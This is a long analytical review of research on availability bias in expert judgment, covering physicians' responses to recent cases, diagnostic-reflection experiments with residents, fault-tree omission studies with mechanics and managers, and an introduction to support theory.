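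Embolism is so rare that a doctor who has seen 56 patients with shortness of breath has about an even chance of never having met a case. If doctors who have never met one go by their own experience, their estimate of the risk will be too low, and their first case will push it in the right direction. Ly could not tell whether the extra tests were wasteful or made up for earlier undertesting. Comparing the share of tests that found an embolism before and after the diagnosis does not help, because Ly defined the earlier period as one without embolisms, so the share was bound to look higher later. Morgenstern is almost certain that less testing is better here, because other evidence suggests that doctors test too much for embolism, but agrees that this study cannot settle it.

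It would be reasonable for a recent case's influence to fade quickly if the risk itself changed quickly. During an influenza outbreak, yesterday's case is good evidence about today's patient, while last month's is not. But embolisms and complications of childbirth are not contagious, so one case should not become irrelevant within days.

The learning explanation fits the obstetricians less well. Someone learning which method of delivery is safer should give the last delivery no more weight than the one before it, and should not discard the lesson after 72 hours. Experienced physicians, whose beliefs rest on more deliveries, should also react less to a new complication, but Li and Colby report that the more experienced physicians in Singh's data switched more often. They add that switching would make sense if consecutive patients closely resembled each other, but that they seldom do.

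The earlier *What Passed is Past?* (Singh, 2019) compared how physicians at two academic hospitals reacted to expected and unexpected bad outcomes in deliveries and intensive care. An ideal learner should react more to the unexpected ones, because a complication in a patient who was always likely to have one reveals little about the treatment. Physicians increased treatment equally after both. After a death, they were also more likely to send their next patient to intensive care, whatever that patient's condition, and the effect faded over the next few patients.

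Jin and colleagues' results are mixed on whether a previous patient influences doctors through learning or memory. The influence was stronger when the patients were similar and when the doctors were less experienced. Both findings fit either explanation, because ideal learners would also be influenced more by similar patients, and less experienced doctors have more to learn. The stronger influence on tired doctors doesn't fit learning, because a previous patient is no better as evidence at the end of a long shift.

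These reactions may harm patients. Singh found that mothers and babies were more likely to die when a physician switched delivery methods after a complication than when a physician switched without one. The effect was small, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the records missed. In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh distinguishes switching delivery methods from ordering a test after missing a diagnosis. The extra test can catch a disease, and may be worthwhile if the doctor had been ordering too few tests. Switching delivery methods has no documented benefit of that kind, and patients mind an unnecessary operation more than an unnecessary test.

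### Changed estimates and changed actions

Ly and Singh measured what doctors did, but availability bias is an error in what people believe. In a simple model, a doctor orders a test when the estimated probability of disease exceeds a threshold, which depends on the dangers of the test and of missing the disease. Testing can therefore increase because the estimate rose or because the threshold fell.

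Even when only the doctor's estimate has changed, the increase in testing doesn't measure the size of that change. For example, a hypothetical doctor might test everyone they think has at least a 5% chance of an embolism and, after a recent case, raise the odds for every patient by a quarter. This would affect testing only for patients whose chance the doctor would otherwise have put between about 4% and 5%. Testing would jump if many patients were in that range and hardly change if few were.

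Doctors can change what they do without learning anything new about a disease. *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (Carroll, Cutler and Jena, 2021) found that emergency physicians in Florida treated 9% fewer patients and spent 5% more on each after being accused of malpractice. The effects were similar when the accuser dropped the case, although a dropped accusation gives doctors little information about how common any disease is. *Doctor Decision-Making and Patient Outcomes*, a review by Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2026), describes research by Chodick and colleagues on primary care doctors who had just seen a patient with newly diagnosed cancer. For about an hour afterwards, the doctors ordered more tests of many kinds, not only tests for cancer. This looks more like an emotional reaction than a higher estimate of how likely one disease is, though some of the tests may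 have been for that same patient.

Mental load can have a similar effect. Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) studied emergency physicians using detailed logs from electronic records and the nearly random assignment of patients to doctors. When physicians had more on their minds, they ordered more tests, and less precise ones, apparently as a substitute for thinking the case through. A difficult patient could therefore increase testing for the rest of a shift just by using up the doctor's attention.

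Fear, distress and overload don't fit Ly's result very well, because they should all increase testing in general, and Ly found an increase only in tests for embolism. Doctors may instead have lowered their threshold for testing for that one disease. A doctor who has just seen how ill an embolism can make someone may become less willing to risk missing the next one, even while thinking it no more likely than before.

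A recent case might also just remind the doctor to consider a diagnosis. Weber, Böckenholt and colleagues (1993), in *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation*, found that a similar earlier case brought a diagnosis to mind sooner, but that base rates still mattered. Some of the physicians in Ly's data may have tested because they remembered to consider an embolism, not because they thought it more likely. An interviewer who asks for the probability of a named disease has already brought it to the doctor's mind, so a recent case may distort the answer less than the increase in testing suggests.

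The evidence on stated probabilities in this group comes mainly from Poses and Anthony's 227 patients and is correlational. To separate changes in doctors' estimates from changes in their thresholds for testing, researchers would need to record a doctor's probability for each patient before the doctor decides whether to test, and track both the probabilities and the decisions in the weeks after a striking case.

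A recent case can also distort the estimate when the interviewer asks about patients one by one. The last thirty patients in the appointment book are too few to estimate the rate of a rare disease. If the true rate is 1.2%, there is a 70% chance that none of them had an embolism, and the estimate will be zero. If one of them did, the estimate will be 3.3%, almost three times too high. A doctor interviewed soon after seeing a patient with an embolism will always overestimate the rate, even with perfect recall. Waiting a few days would not help, because that patient would still be among the last thirty. The interviewer would need several hundred consecutive patients, which means using the clinic's records instead of the doctor's memory.

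## Medical residents asked to re-examine each case

Ly's hospital records show that emergency physicians tested more patients after finding an embolism, but not whether the extra tests were a mistake. In an experiment, researchers can choose the recent case and write the next one so that they know the right diagnosis. Several teams have done this with residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. Some of these teams then asked a form of case-by-case question by having the residents re-examine each case in a structured way, to see whether the errors would disappear.

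### Look-alike cases in Rotterdam

Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents in internal medicine. The residents first read six written cases and judged the diagnosis suggested for each. They then diagnosed eight new cases by first impression. Four of these resembled cases they had just read but had different diagnoses. Finally, they diagnosed the four look-alikes again using structured reflection. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* and later experiments describe the usual steps:

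1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings one would expect if it were right but that are missing from the case.
5. Name other possible diagnoses and make the same three lists for each.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

The fourth step may be the most useful against availability bias, because a symptom that the patient doesn't have is easy to overlook.

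The average scores, out of a possible 4, were as follows.

| Residents | Other cases, first impression | Look-alikes, first impression | Look-alikes, after reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents scored 0.64 points lower on the look-alikes than on the other cases. On average, each resident gave the diagnosis of an earlier case 1.44 times if they had read that case and 0.72 times if they had not. Confusion with the earlier case could therefore explain the whole drop in their scores. Reflection raised their scores by 0.48 points, three quarters of the drop.

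The first-year residents did better on the look-alikes than on the other cases. Averaged over both years of residents, the scores for the two kinds of case were almost identical (1.79 and 1.81). The evidence of bias in this experiment therefore comes entirely from 18 second-year residents. They may have seen enough patients to diagnose by resemblance, while first-year residents still work through the findings one by one. That could explain why the first-years did not show the bias, but not why the earlier cases seemed to help them. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) presented the result as a finding about experience, but a single year's difference in training is weak support for that conclusion.

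It is also unclear why reflection helped. The first-year residents improved too, although they had no bias to correct. Nobody re-examined the cases without following the steps, and nobody reflected on the other four cases, so some of the gain may have come from having more time. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* raises the same doubt about a related experiment. Time is also a practical problem. In an editorial quoted by Reuters Health, the physicians Stephen Pauker and John Wong wrote that doctors can reflect like this only on selected patients, and that the study did not show how to select them.

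### Residents who had read about dengue

Doctors can become biased by reading about a disease, even without seeing a patient who has it. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014) had 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be a separate study, the residents diagnosed cases that resembled one disease or the other. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases resembling the disease they had read about and 0.70 on the rest. An encyclopedia entry provides little evidence about what the next patient is likely to have, so this reaction is hard to defend as reasonable learning.

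Li, Cheng and Liu (2020), in *Availability Bias Causes Misdiagnoses by Physicians*, ran a similar experiment with 46 residents in Wenzhou, China. Half, chosen at random, watched a news report about dengue fever and checked an encyclopedia entry on it for mistakes. The others did neither. Six hours later, all the residents diagnosed eight cases, choosing from four options for each. One patient had dengue, three had diseases that resemble it, and four had unrelated diseases. The residents then reflected on some of the cases and answered again. The table shows the share of residents who were right.

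| True diagnosis | No dengue material: first answer | After reflection | Dengue material: first answer | After reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measles | 74% | 87% | 43% | 65% |
| Typhoid | 83% | 70% | 52% | 78% |
| Scarlet fever | 96% | not asked | 74% | not asked |
| Dengue | 70% | 91% | 96% | 96% |

Residents who had seen the dengue material misdiagnosed the three look-alike cases as dengue 23 times, compared with 7 times for the other residents. The two groups did about equally well on the unrelated cases, so the material had not made residents worse at diagnosis in general.

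Li and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement after reflection on any case, and concluded that reflection does not repair the bias well. They suggest that a wrong first diagnosis can lead to further errors, such as looking mainly for evidence that confirms it. But their figures suggest that reflection may have helped. On measles and typhoid together, the residents who had seen the dengue material gave 22 right answers out of 46 at first and 33 after reflection. The other residents gave 36 both times. Reflection therefore recovered 11 of the 14 right answers that residents seem to have lost because of the material, a similar share to that in Rotterdam. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. The researchers also compared the same residents' first and second answers using a statistical test meant for two separate groups of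 people, which probably made an improvement harder to detect.

But 13 of those 46 answers were still wrong after reflection, and among residents who had not seen the material, three fewer diagnosed typhoid correctly after reflecting than before.

The dengue material also helped residents recognise the patient who really had dengue. It raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on that case and lowered it by about 28 points on the average look-alike. With effects of that size, it would improve diagnosis overall in a place where slightly more than half of the patients with such symptoms had dengue. The experiment showed a net harm because it included three look-alikes for every case of dengue. Some residents may also have taken the news report as a sign that dengue was spreading, which would be a sensible reason to suspect it more.

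Li and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for assuming that residents would find the look-alikes and the other cases equally hard. In their own study, residents who had not seen the dengue material scored 0.80 on the four dengue-related cases and 0.59 on the unrelated ones, so the assumption can be badly wrong. This criticism applies less to the Rotterdam experiment, because different residents read different first cases there, so the same patient could be a look-alike for one resident and an ordinary case for another.

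### Knowing what tells two diseases apart

Two experiments published in 2020 tested whether knowledge of the diseases protects doctors from the bias. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020), 91 second-year residents in Brazil did a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For each case, the residents listed findings for and against several diagnoses, much as in structured reflection. They then marked which findings fitted more than one disease and which fitted only one. Afterwards they compared their lists with those of four experts and noted the distinguishing findings they had missed.

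A week later, the residents rated the suggested diagnoses for a set of cases. One case was either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. The residents then diagnosed three new cases of diarrhoea and three of jaundice, none caused by either disease. They received no advice on how to reason.

Each resident had done the exercise on one group of diseases and not the other. The results can therefore be grouped by whether residents had studied the diseases being tested and whether they had just read a look-alike case. Scores are out of 1.

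| | No recent look-alike | Recent look-alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had studied these diseases | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Had not studied them | 0.36 | 0.24 |

When residents had recently seen a look-alike case, those who had studied the diseases scored 0.16 higher than those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). They also gave the look-alike's diagnosis half as often, an average of 0.30 times in three cases instead of 0.60. When residents had not recently seen a look-alike, the difference in scores was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. The exercise therefore did more than make the cases easier in general.

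Mamede and colleagues estimated the harm done by the bias at 0.17, the difference between 0.41 and 0.24. But the residents had studied the diseases behind the 0.41 and not those behind the 0.24, so the difference also includes the benefit of studying. Among residents who had not studied the diseases, the recent look-alike lowered the score by 0.12, from 0.36 to 0.24. Even the best scores were low because the researchers had chosen difficult cases. Nobody checked whether the protection lasted longer than a week.

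Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, measured what residents already knew instead of teaching them. In Rotterdam, 62 residents read a few cases with suggested diagnoses and then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled the earlier ones. They then took a test on each disease, with at most two seconds to decide whether a finding belonged to it. The researchers scored only the findings that distinguish the disease from similar ones, and used the scores to divide the residents into a more and a less knowledgeable half.

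The more knowledgeable half of the residents mistook a look-alike for the earlier disease an average of 0.35 times in four cases, compared with 0.97 times for the other half. When residents had not read the earlier case, the two halves made this mistake about equally often, 0.52 and 0.61 times. The two halves had similar years in practice and reported similar experience with the diseases. They also took almost the same time over the look-alikes, about 80 seconds each, so the more knowledgeable residents do not seem to have resisted the bias by thinking longer.

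The researchers could not assign knowledge at random, so the more knowledgeable residents may have been better doctors in other ways. The Brazilian experiment did assign the studying at random, and its results point in the same direction.

Bayes' rule suggests why knowledge matters most after a resident has seen a look-alike disease. Suppose a patient has coeliac disease, which can look like inflammatory bowel disease, and a resident starts out thinking the two equally likely. One finding is ten times as likely in coeliac disease as in inflammatory bowel disease, but this resident thinks it is only twice as likely. The finding brings the odds to 2 to 1 for coeliac disease, so the diagnosis is right despite the poor knowledge. Now suppose a recent case of inflammatory bowel disease has made that disease seem four times as likely as coeliac disease at the start. The same finding then leaves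 the odds at 2 to 1 for the wrong disease. A resident who knows the finding's true strength reaches 10 to 4 for coeliac disease and is still right. In this example, knowledge leaves the starting odds just as biased but lets the resident give the finding enough weight to overcome them.

This would also explain why reflection sometimes fails. Residents can list a finding as evidence against their first diagnosis only if they know that it counts against that diagnosis. Mamede and colleagues conclude that a more thorough analysis apparently overcomes the bias only when the doctor knows the critical findings well. This is plausible, but neither of the 2020 experiments had residents reflect on the test cases, so nobody has directly compared how much reflection helps more and less knowledgeable residents.

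The best indirect evidence comes from Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. An earlier review by Lambe, Kelly and other colleagues had found structured reflection the most consistently successful of the methods for improving diagnosis, although Mamede or Schmidt was the first author of four of the five supporting studies. The 2018 experiment tested reflection on 186 medical students, without creating any bias beforehand. Students who gave only a first impression were right in 47% of cases, compared with 42% for those who reflected and had to name two alternatives, and 41% for those who reflected and had to name six. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

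While reflecting, students listed the right diagnosis among the possibilities in about 70% of cases, but they chose it as their final answer in only about 40%. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one 30 times and from the right answer to a wrong one 40 times. They seem to have thought of the right disease without knowing how to recognise it. Lambe and colleagues suggest instead that students already analyse a case carefully when asked for a first impression, so telling them to reflect helps little.

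The same experiment offers evidence on whether long lists backfire by making alternatives seem scarce. Students who had to name six alternatives named only three on average, so many must have found it hard. Yet their confidence in their first diagnosis changed no differently from that of students who had to name two.

### When an earlier case helps or has no effect

An earlier case can also improve a diagnosis. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning*, point out that most experiments showing harm use an earlier case that resembles the new one but has a different diagnosis. Remembering the earlier case can then only mislead. They wrote cases that fitted two diagnoses equally well, such as pneumonia and a pulmonary embolism, and gave them to medical students, emergency medicine residents and senior emergency physicians. For most of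 these cases, participants had first read clear examples of one of the two diagnoses.

The participants did not favour the diagnosis they had just seen, although they should have if recent cases bias doctors. Reading an earlier case of either disease made the students more likely to name one of the two fitting diagnoses (84% to 94% of cases, compared with 73% otherwise). Monteiro and colleagues think the earlier case reminded students of a group of related diseases. This might also be why the first-year residents in the 2010 experiment did better on the look-alikes.

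However, Monteiro and colleagues counted both diagnoses as right, which made harm from an earlier case as hard to detect as benefit had been in the earlier experiments. They chose this scoring only after seeing the first results. The residents and senior physicians named one of the two diagnoses about 98% of the time, so an earlier case could hardly have helped them. The cases also contained equally strong signs of both diseases, so an experienced doctor would probably think of both regardless of what they had read before.

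In a large study, *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) used the Rotterdam method with 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States but failed to produce the bias. Reading a look-alike case first did not significantly increase the number of residents who gave its diagnosis. Mamede was one of the researchers, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. The 62 residents who took the knowledge test had also shown no significant effect overall. A single recent case evidently misleads some residents on some cases, but not reliably.

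Staal and colleagues also found that residents spent an average of 115 seconds on right diagnoses and 129 seconds on wrong ones. Residents probably spent longer on cases they found difficult, so the difference doesn't mean that taking more time causes mistakes. But it also doesn't support the idea that doctors would make fewer errors if they slowed down.

### From diagnoses to estimates

All of these researchers scored residents' diagnoses, which reveal little about how likely the residents thought each diagnosis was. If reflection lowers a resident's probability of dengue from 80% to 55%, the diagnosis is still dengue and the score does not improve. But a fall from 51% to 49% could change the diagnosis and count as a complete success. The scores therefore cannot show how much reflection reduces the error in residents' probabilities.

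The residents also had a written case to go back to when they reflected, and it contained all the information they needed. Someone estimating a death rate or a failure rate has no such case. A doctor asked what share of feverish patients have dengue has no rash or blood count to weigh against a vivid memory. That share is the prior in Bayes' rule, and none of the reflection steps involved considering how common a disease is. The residents recovered three quarters of their lost accuracy on written cases, but that is no reason to expect a similar correction when an expert estimates a rate from memory.

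The evenly balanced cases written by Monteiro and colleagues could be used to measure how the bias affects probability estimates. Ten experienced emergency physicians had rated each case on a scale from 0 for one diagnosis to 100 for the other, and the researchers kept only cases with an average between 40 and 60. A participant's estimate could therefore have been compared with a target of about 50%, although that target was based on expert opinion rather than patients' outcomes. But the participants wrote down only a diagnosis. If researchers asked for a probability after participants had recently seen a similar case, and again after they reflected, they could measure how far the similar case moved the estimate and how far reflection moved it back.

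## Mechanics and managers given incomplete lists of causes

Unlike the residents, someone estimating how often a machine will fail has to rely on memories of earlier failures, perhaps helped by a list of possible causes. In the 1970s, psychologists tested what happens when such a list is incomplete. Experienced mechanics largely overlooked the missing causes, though they must have known them from their daily work. This result is the clearest evidence that experts can fail to recall what they know.

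### What a fault tree is

A fault tree is a branching list of what can go wrong with a system. The failure is at the top, its main causes are on the branches below, and each branch divides into more specific causes. Engineers first used fault trees in 1961 to study a missile launch control system. The method is especially useful for systems too new to have a record of failures. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces a tree for a salt mine that stores radioactive waste. In this tree, groundwater might carry the waste out if someone accidentally drilled into the mine or sealed the shaft badly. A volcano or a large meteorite might also release the waste directly.

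If each cause is enough to produce the failure, and the causes are independent, then

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the separate causes. When these are all small, the result is close to their sum. Asking an expert to fill in such a tree is therefore a kind of subgroup question, and leaving out a cause lowers the total by roughly that cause's probability. An analyst can guard against omissions by adding a branch for all other problems, but then somebody has to estimate how much belongs there.

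### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people make that estimate. They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car would not start, and to divide the delays among the causes in a fault tree. The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. It also had a seventh branch for all other problems. Details under the named branches included lights left on and a faulty starter motor.

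Some students saw a shortened tree without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Others saw one without the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The table shows the average share of failures each group assigned to each cause, for the full tree and for a tree that left out the starting system, ignition and mischief.

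| Cause | Students, full tree (93) | Students, shortened tree (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, shortened tree (16) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown | 11% | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown | 25% | not shown |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Mischief | 5% | not shown | 3% | not shown |
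| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 47% of failures to the three branches omitted from the shortened tree and "all other problems" combined. Students who saw the shortened tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. The 26 students who saw the other shortened tree should have put 61% there, but put 23%.

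Even the rise from 8% to 14% is weak evidence that students remembered the missing branches. Their answers had to add up to 100%, so removing three branches, including the starting and ignition systems, would raise the others anyway. If the students had forgotten those branches completely and scaled up the rest in proportion, they would have given 43% to the battery, 32% to the fuel system, 12% to other engine problems and 13% to everything else. Their answers were within about a percentage point of these figures.

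The mechanics gave "all other problems" 22% when they should have given it 44%. If they had completely forgotten the omitted causes, they would have given it 10%, so they made about a third of the necessary correction, while the students with the same tree made almost none. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, although with so few mechanics, some of the difference between them and the students could be due to chance.

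Still, the mechanics made a large error about something they knew well. Those with the full tree blamed the ignition system alone for 25% of failures, more than those with an incomplete tree gave to all unlisted causes combined. Exposure bias cannot explain the gap, because both groups had presumably seen the same kinds of breakdown. Under the formula for recalled odds, the answers from mechanics with an incomplete tree are consistent with recalling unlisted causes at about a third of the rate of listed ones.

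Fischhoff and colleagues compared the answers people gave with the shortened trees to those given with the full tree, not to repair records, so the experiment tested consistency rather than accuracy. Even with the full tree, mechanics blamed the battery for 41% of failures and students for 26%, so at least one group was well off the truth, and it may have been the mechanics. The question covered any delay of a minute or more, and a driver who has flooded the engine or left the car in gear can often solve the problem without a mechanic. Mechanics may therefore see too few of these minor failures, and a complete list of causes would not correct for that.

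### When the list is short, the total falls

Slovic and colleagues report a second study that repeated the main result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged a failure to start, from any cause, less likely than people who saw the full tree did. Dividing 100 failures among their causes could not have shown this, because it doesn't involve estimating how often cars fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore lower the estimate of the overall failure rate, which is a danger for anyone who uses a list to make that estimate.

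The mechanics' answers give an idea of how large the error could be. Suppose a fleet of cars has 100 failed starts a year, divided among causes as the mechanics with the full tree estimated. An engineer has accurate records for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, which account for 56 of the 100. For the rest, the engineer asks mechanics with the shortened tree, who attribute 22% of failures to other causes. The engineer then assumes that the 56 recorded failures are 78% of the total, and estimates just over 70 failures a year instead of 100.

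The evidence does not show whether an incomplete list is worse than no list, because Fischhoff and colleagues compared only different fault trees. They had no group that estimated the failure rate without a tree. People in such a group might also have forgotten the ignition system, and perhaps the battery as well.

### Managers who extended the list themselves

Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found the same error in managers from the hospitality industry. Russo and Paul Schoemaker later described the design in *Managing Overconfidence* (MIT Sloan Management Review). One branch of the fault tree listed twelve causes, and the researchers removed six of them. If the managers had kept all the major causes in mind, they would have moved the probability of those six to the "all other" category, but they moved very little of it.

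Dubé-Rioux and Russo also tried having managers think of further causes before making their estimates, which reduced the error but did not remove it. The managers improved without new information, which supports the view that they had known about at least some of the missing causes but had failed to think of them.

The remedy was incomplete partly because the managers mostly came up with short-term causes. These are probably easier to remember because they happen at a particular time and have visible effects. A restaurant manager can remember the week the cook left or the freezer broke, but may have no single event to remember if the restaurant loses customers over five years because the neighbourhood is changing. The extra causes that managers supplied were therefore also subject to availability bias.

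An invented example shows how such a list could improve the estimate of the total while distorting the picture of what causes it. Suppose a restaurant owner's list omits causes that account for 40% of business failures, split equally between short-term and long-term causes. The owner thinks of every listed cause but only a fifth of the unlisted ones, and so attributes 12% of failures to unlisted causes. After trying to think of more, the owner recalls four fifths of the short-term unlisted causes but still only a fifth of the long-term ones. The estimate for unlisted causes rises to 25%, closer to the true 40%. But the owner now thinks short-term unlisted causes are four times as common as long-term ones, when they are equally common.

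An interviewer might do better by asking separately for causes that build up over months or years, because this would remind the expert of ones that a general request misses. Dubé-Rioux and Russo's result is a reason to try this, but it does not show that the approach would work.

Thinking of more causes also cannot help when nobody has considered the cause before. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged five emergency cooling systems that were supposed to be independent, because their electrical cables ran close together. An engineer who had never considered that possibility could not recall it. Such omissions are closer to exposure bias or a failure of imagination than to availability bias, and preventing them requires outside reviewers or accident records from other plants.

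### Forgotten causes and misplaced causes

People who see a shortened tree may remember the missing causes but put them on the wrong branch. Hirt and Castellan (1988) proposed that people redefine the remaining categories, whose boundaries are often unclear. A mechanic who sees no branch for ignition might count a bad spark plug as an engine problem. The mechanic would then assign too little probability to "all other problems" without having forgotten any causes.

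Some causes in the car tree could fit under more than one branch. It placed a defective ignition switch under the starting system, for example, although many people would look for it under ignition. The mechanics' answers also suggest that they moved some of the missing causes to other branches. If they had just forgotten some of those causes, the shares for the battery and the fuel system should have risen in the same proportion. But the battery's share rose by less than a fifth, from 41% to 48%, while the fuel system's more than doubled, from 10% to 23%. With either a fuel fault or an ignition fault, the engine can turn over without starting. However, the two groups of mechanics were so small that the difference could also be due to chance.

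If a mechanic puts a bad spark plug under engine problems, the division between branches is wrong but the total number of failures stays the same, whereas forgetting spark plugs makes the total too low. Forgetting can therefore explain why people who saw shortened trees judged failures to be less likely overall, which misplaced causes cannot easily explain.

People may also trust the list, assuming that whoever drew the tree included everything important and left only rare problems for the last category. Giving that category a small share would then be a reasonable response to the tree, not an error of memory. The 1978 instructions said that the categories were probably incomplete, but not that they left out something as common as a dead battery.

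Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They tested trust by varying how credible the story behind the tree was, and measured availability by having people produce causes of the failure, separately from any estimates. They assessed the effect of ambiguity by observing how people sorted causes into categories. Participants had clear ideas of what a credible fault tree should contain, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the underestimation to credibility. They found that availability was a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and that ambiguity made the error worse whenever a tree's designer could not remove it.

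This is good evidence that forgetting plays a part, because Russo and Kolzow watched people produce causes, while earlier researchers had to infer what people remembered from the estimates alone. The result also suggests that clearer definitions of the branches would reduce the number of misplaced causes, but that only a fuller list or better recall can restore the forgotten ones.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found in 1978 that people attributed a larger share of the failures to a branch when it was presented as two branches. Adding more detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, which fits availability less well. If people judged entirely by the causes that came to mind, extra detail should have had a larger effect, because it reminds them of specific causes. Support theory explains the effect of splitting in terms of the evidence people find for each description.

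Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, offer a simpler explanation, in which memory plays little part. They suggest that people start by giving every category on the list the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. On this account, splitting a branch raises its share because it now starts with two equal portions instead of one. Removing branches lowers the share of the omitted causes because together they start with only one portion. In Fox and Clemen's five studies, estimates depended on how the possibilities were divided. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose field includes the study of such estimates, showed it.

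Equal starting shares cannot fully explain the car experiment, though. In the full tree, the three branches that were later removed and "all other problems" made up four of the seven categories, so together they would start with 57%. In the shortened tree, "all other problems" was one of four categories and would start with 25%. Even someone who didn't adjust these starting shares would therefore lower the share of these causes by only 32 percentage points. The students lowered it by 33 points with one shortened tree and 38 with the other, even though they clearly did adjust, since with the full tree they gave the battery five times the share they gave mischief. Something else, most likely forgetting, must also have lowered their estimates.

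The two explanations lead to different advice for interviewers. If people forget unlisted causes, adding real causes to the list should always help, but if they start from equal shares, adding many rare causes will make those causes look too common. To guard against both errors, an interviewer could list all the major causes and combine the rare ones, so that no branch covers a tiny share of the failures.

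### What people recall and how easily they recall it

Asking people to think of more causes could also backfire if they took the difficulty of finding the last few as a sign that "all other problems" were rare. Experts would do this if they judged by how easily causes come to mind rather than by the causes they recall.

The idea goes back to experiments on assertiveness that Schwarz and colleagues published in 1991. Listing many examples of their own assertive behaviour lowered people's ratings of their assertiveness, and listing many unassertive examples raised them. The effect reversed when people had reason to think that background music had affected how easily they remembered. They then seemed to judge themselves by the examples, since the music might explain why recalling them was difficult.

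Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, applied this idea to fault trees in four experiments. In the first, when the tree was incomplete, people who knew more about the subject gave "all other problems" a share that was closer to the right one but still too small. The mechanics and the students differed in the same way in 1978.

In the second experiment, Ofir had people list either a few or many reasons for the failure. Those who listed more found the task harder and gave "all other problems" a smaller share. If people had judged by the number of reasons they recalled, the longer list should have raised that share. Ofir concluded that the difficulty of coming up with reasons had made other problems seem uncommon.

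In the third and fourth experiments, how easily reasons came to mind influenced less knowledgeable people, while more knowledgeable people relied on the reasons they recalled. This could explain why thinking of further causes helped Dubé-Rioux and Russo's managers, who were professionals judging problems in their own industry. If so, it would be reasonable to ask experts for a long list, but risky to ask beginners for one.

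Consumers showed a related pattern in the last of the four studies in *The availability heuristic and perceived risk* (Folkes, 1988). Those who said they could easily recall a product failing also judged it more likely to fail. They may have been using ease of recall as evidence, but someone who had owned several faulty products would both recall failures more easily and have more of them to count. Ofir's second experiment separates ease from number better, because the people who listed more reasons also found the task harder.

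There are two reasons to be cautious about applying Ofir's results to an interview. First, experts often have to answer questions at the edge of their specialty, where they know less. A mechanic who knows petrol engines well might be closer to a beginner on the electronics of a new model. Second, the experiments belong to the literature on ease of retrieval, whose main effect is now in doubt, so long lists may be less of a danger than Ofir's second experiment suggests, even for people who know little.

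The evidence that people overlook unlisted causes is stronger, because Fischhoff and colleagues found this in students and mechanics, and Dubé-Rioux and Russo found it again in managers from a different industry. An interviewer choosing between the two risks should therefore worry more about a list that is too short. They can also limit the difficulty by listing the major causes first and asking the expert for only a few more under each heading.

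## How naming subgroups changes a probability estimate

In the fault-tree experiments, even professionals gave unlisted causes too little weight. An interviewer tries to prevent this by asking about every subgroup by name and adding up the answers. The total is usually higher than the answer to a direct question. This is an improvement only if the direct answer was too low, and the size of the change depends on which subgroups the interviewer names.

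### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which they call its support. Someone deciding between A and B compares the two amounts:

judged probability of A over B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. If a patient's symptoms bring to mind three times as much evidence for migraine as for a sinus infection, the judged probability of migraine is 75%.

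Two descriptions of the same event can have different support. Unpacking means replacing a broad description with a list of its components. If A consists of A₁ and A₂ and nothing else, the theory in its later form assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

A subgroup question names the components of a description and asks for a separate judgement of each. Naming the components, even within a single description, can raise support because the list reminds people of possibilities or makes them more prominent. Judging each component separately and adding the results can raise it further.

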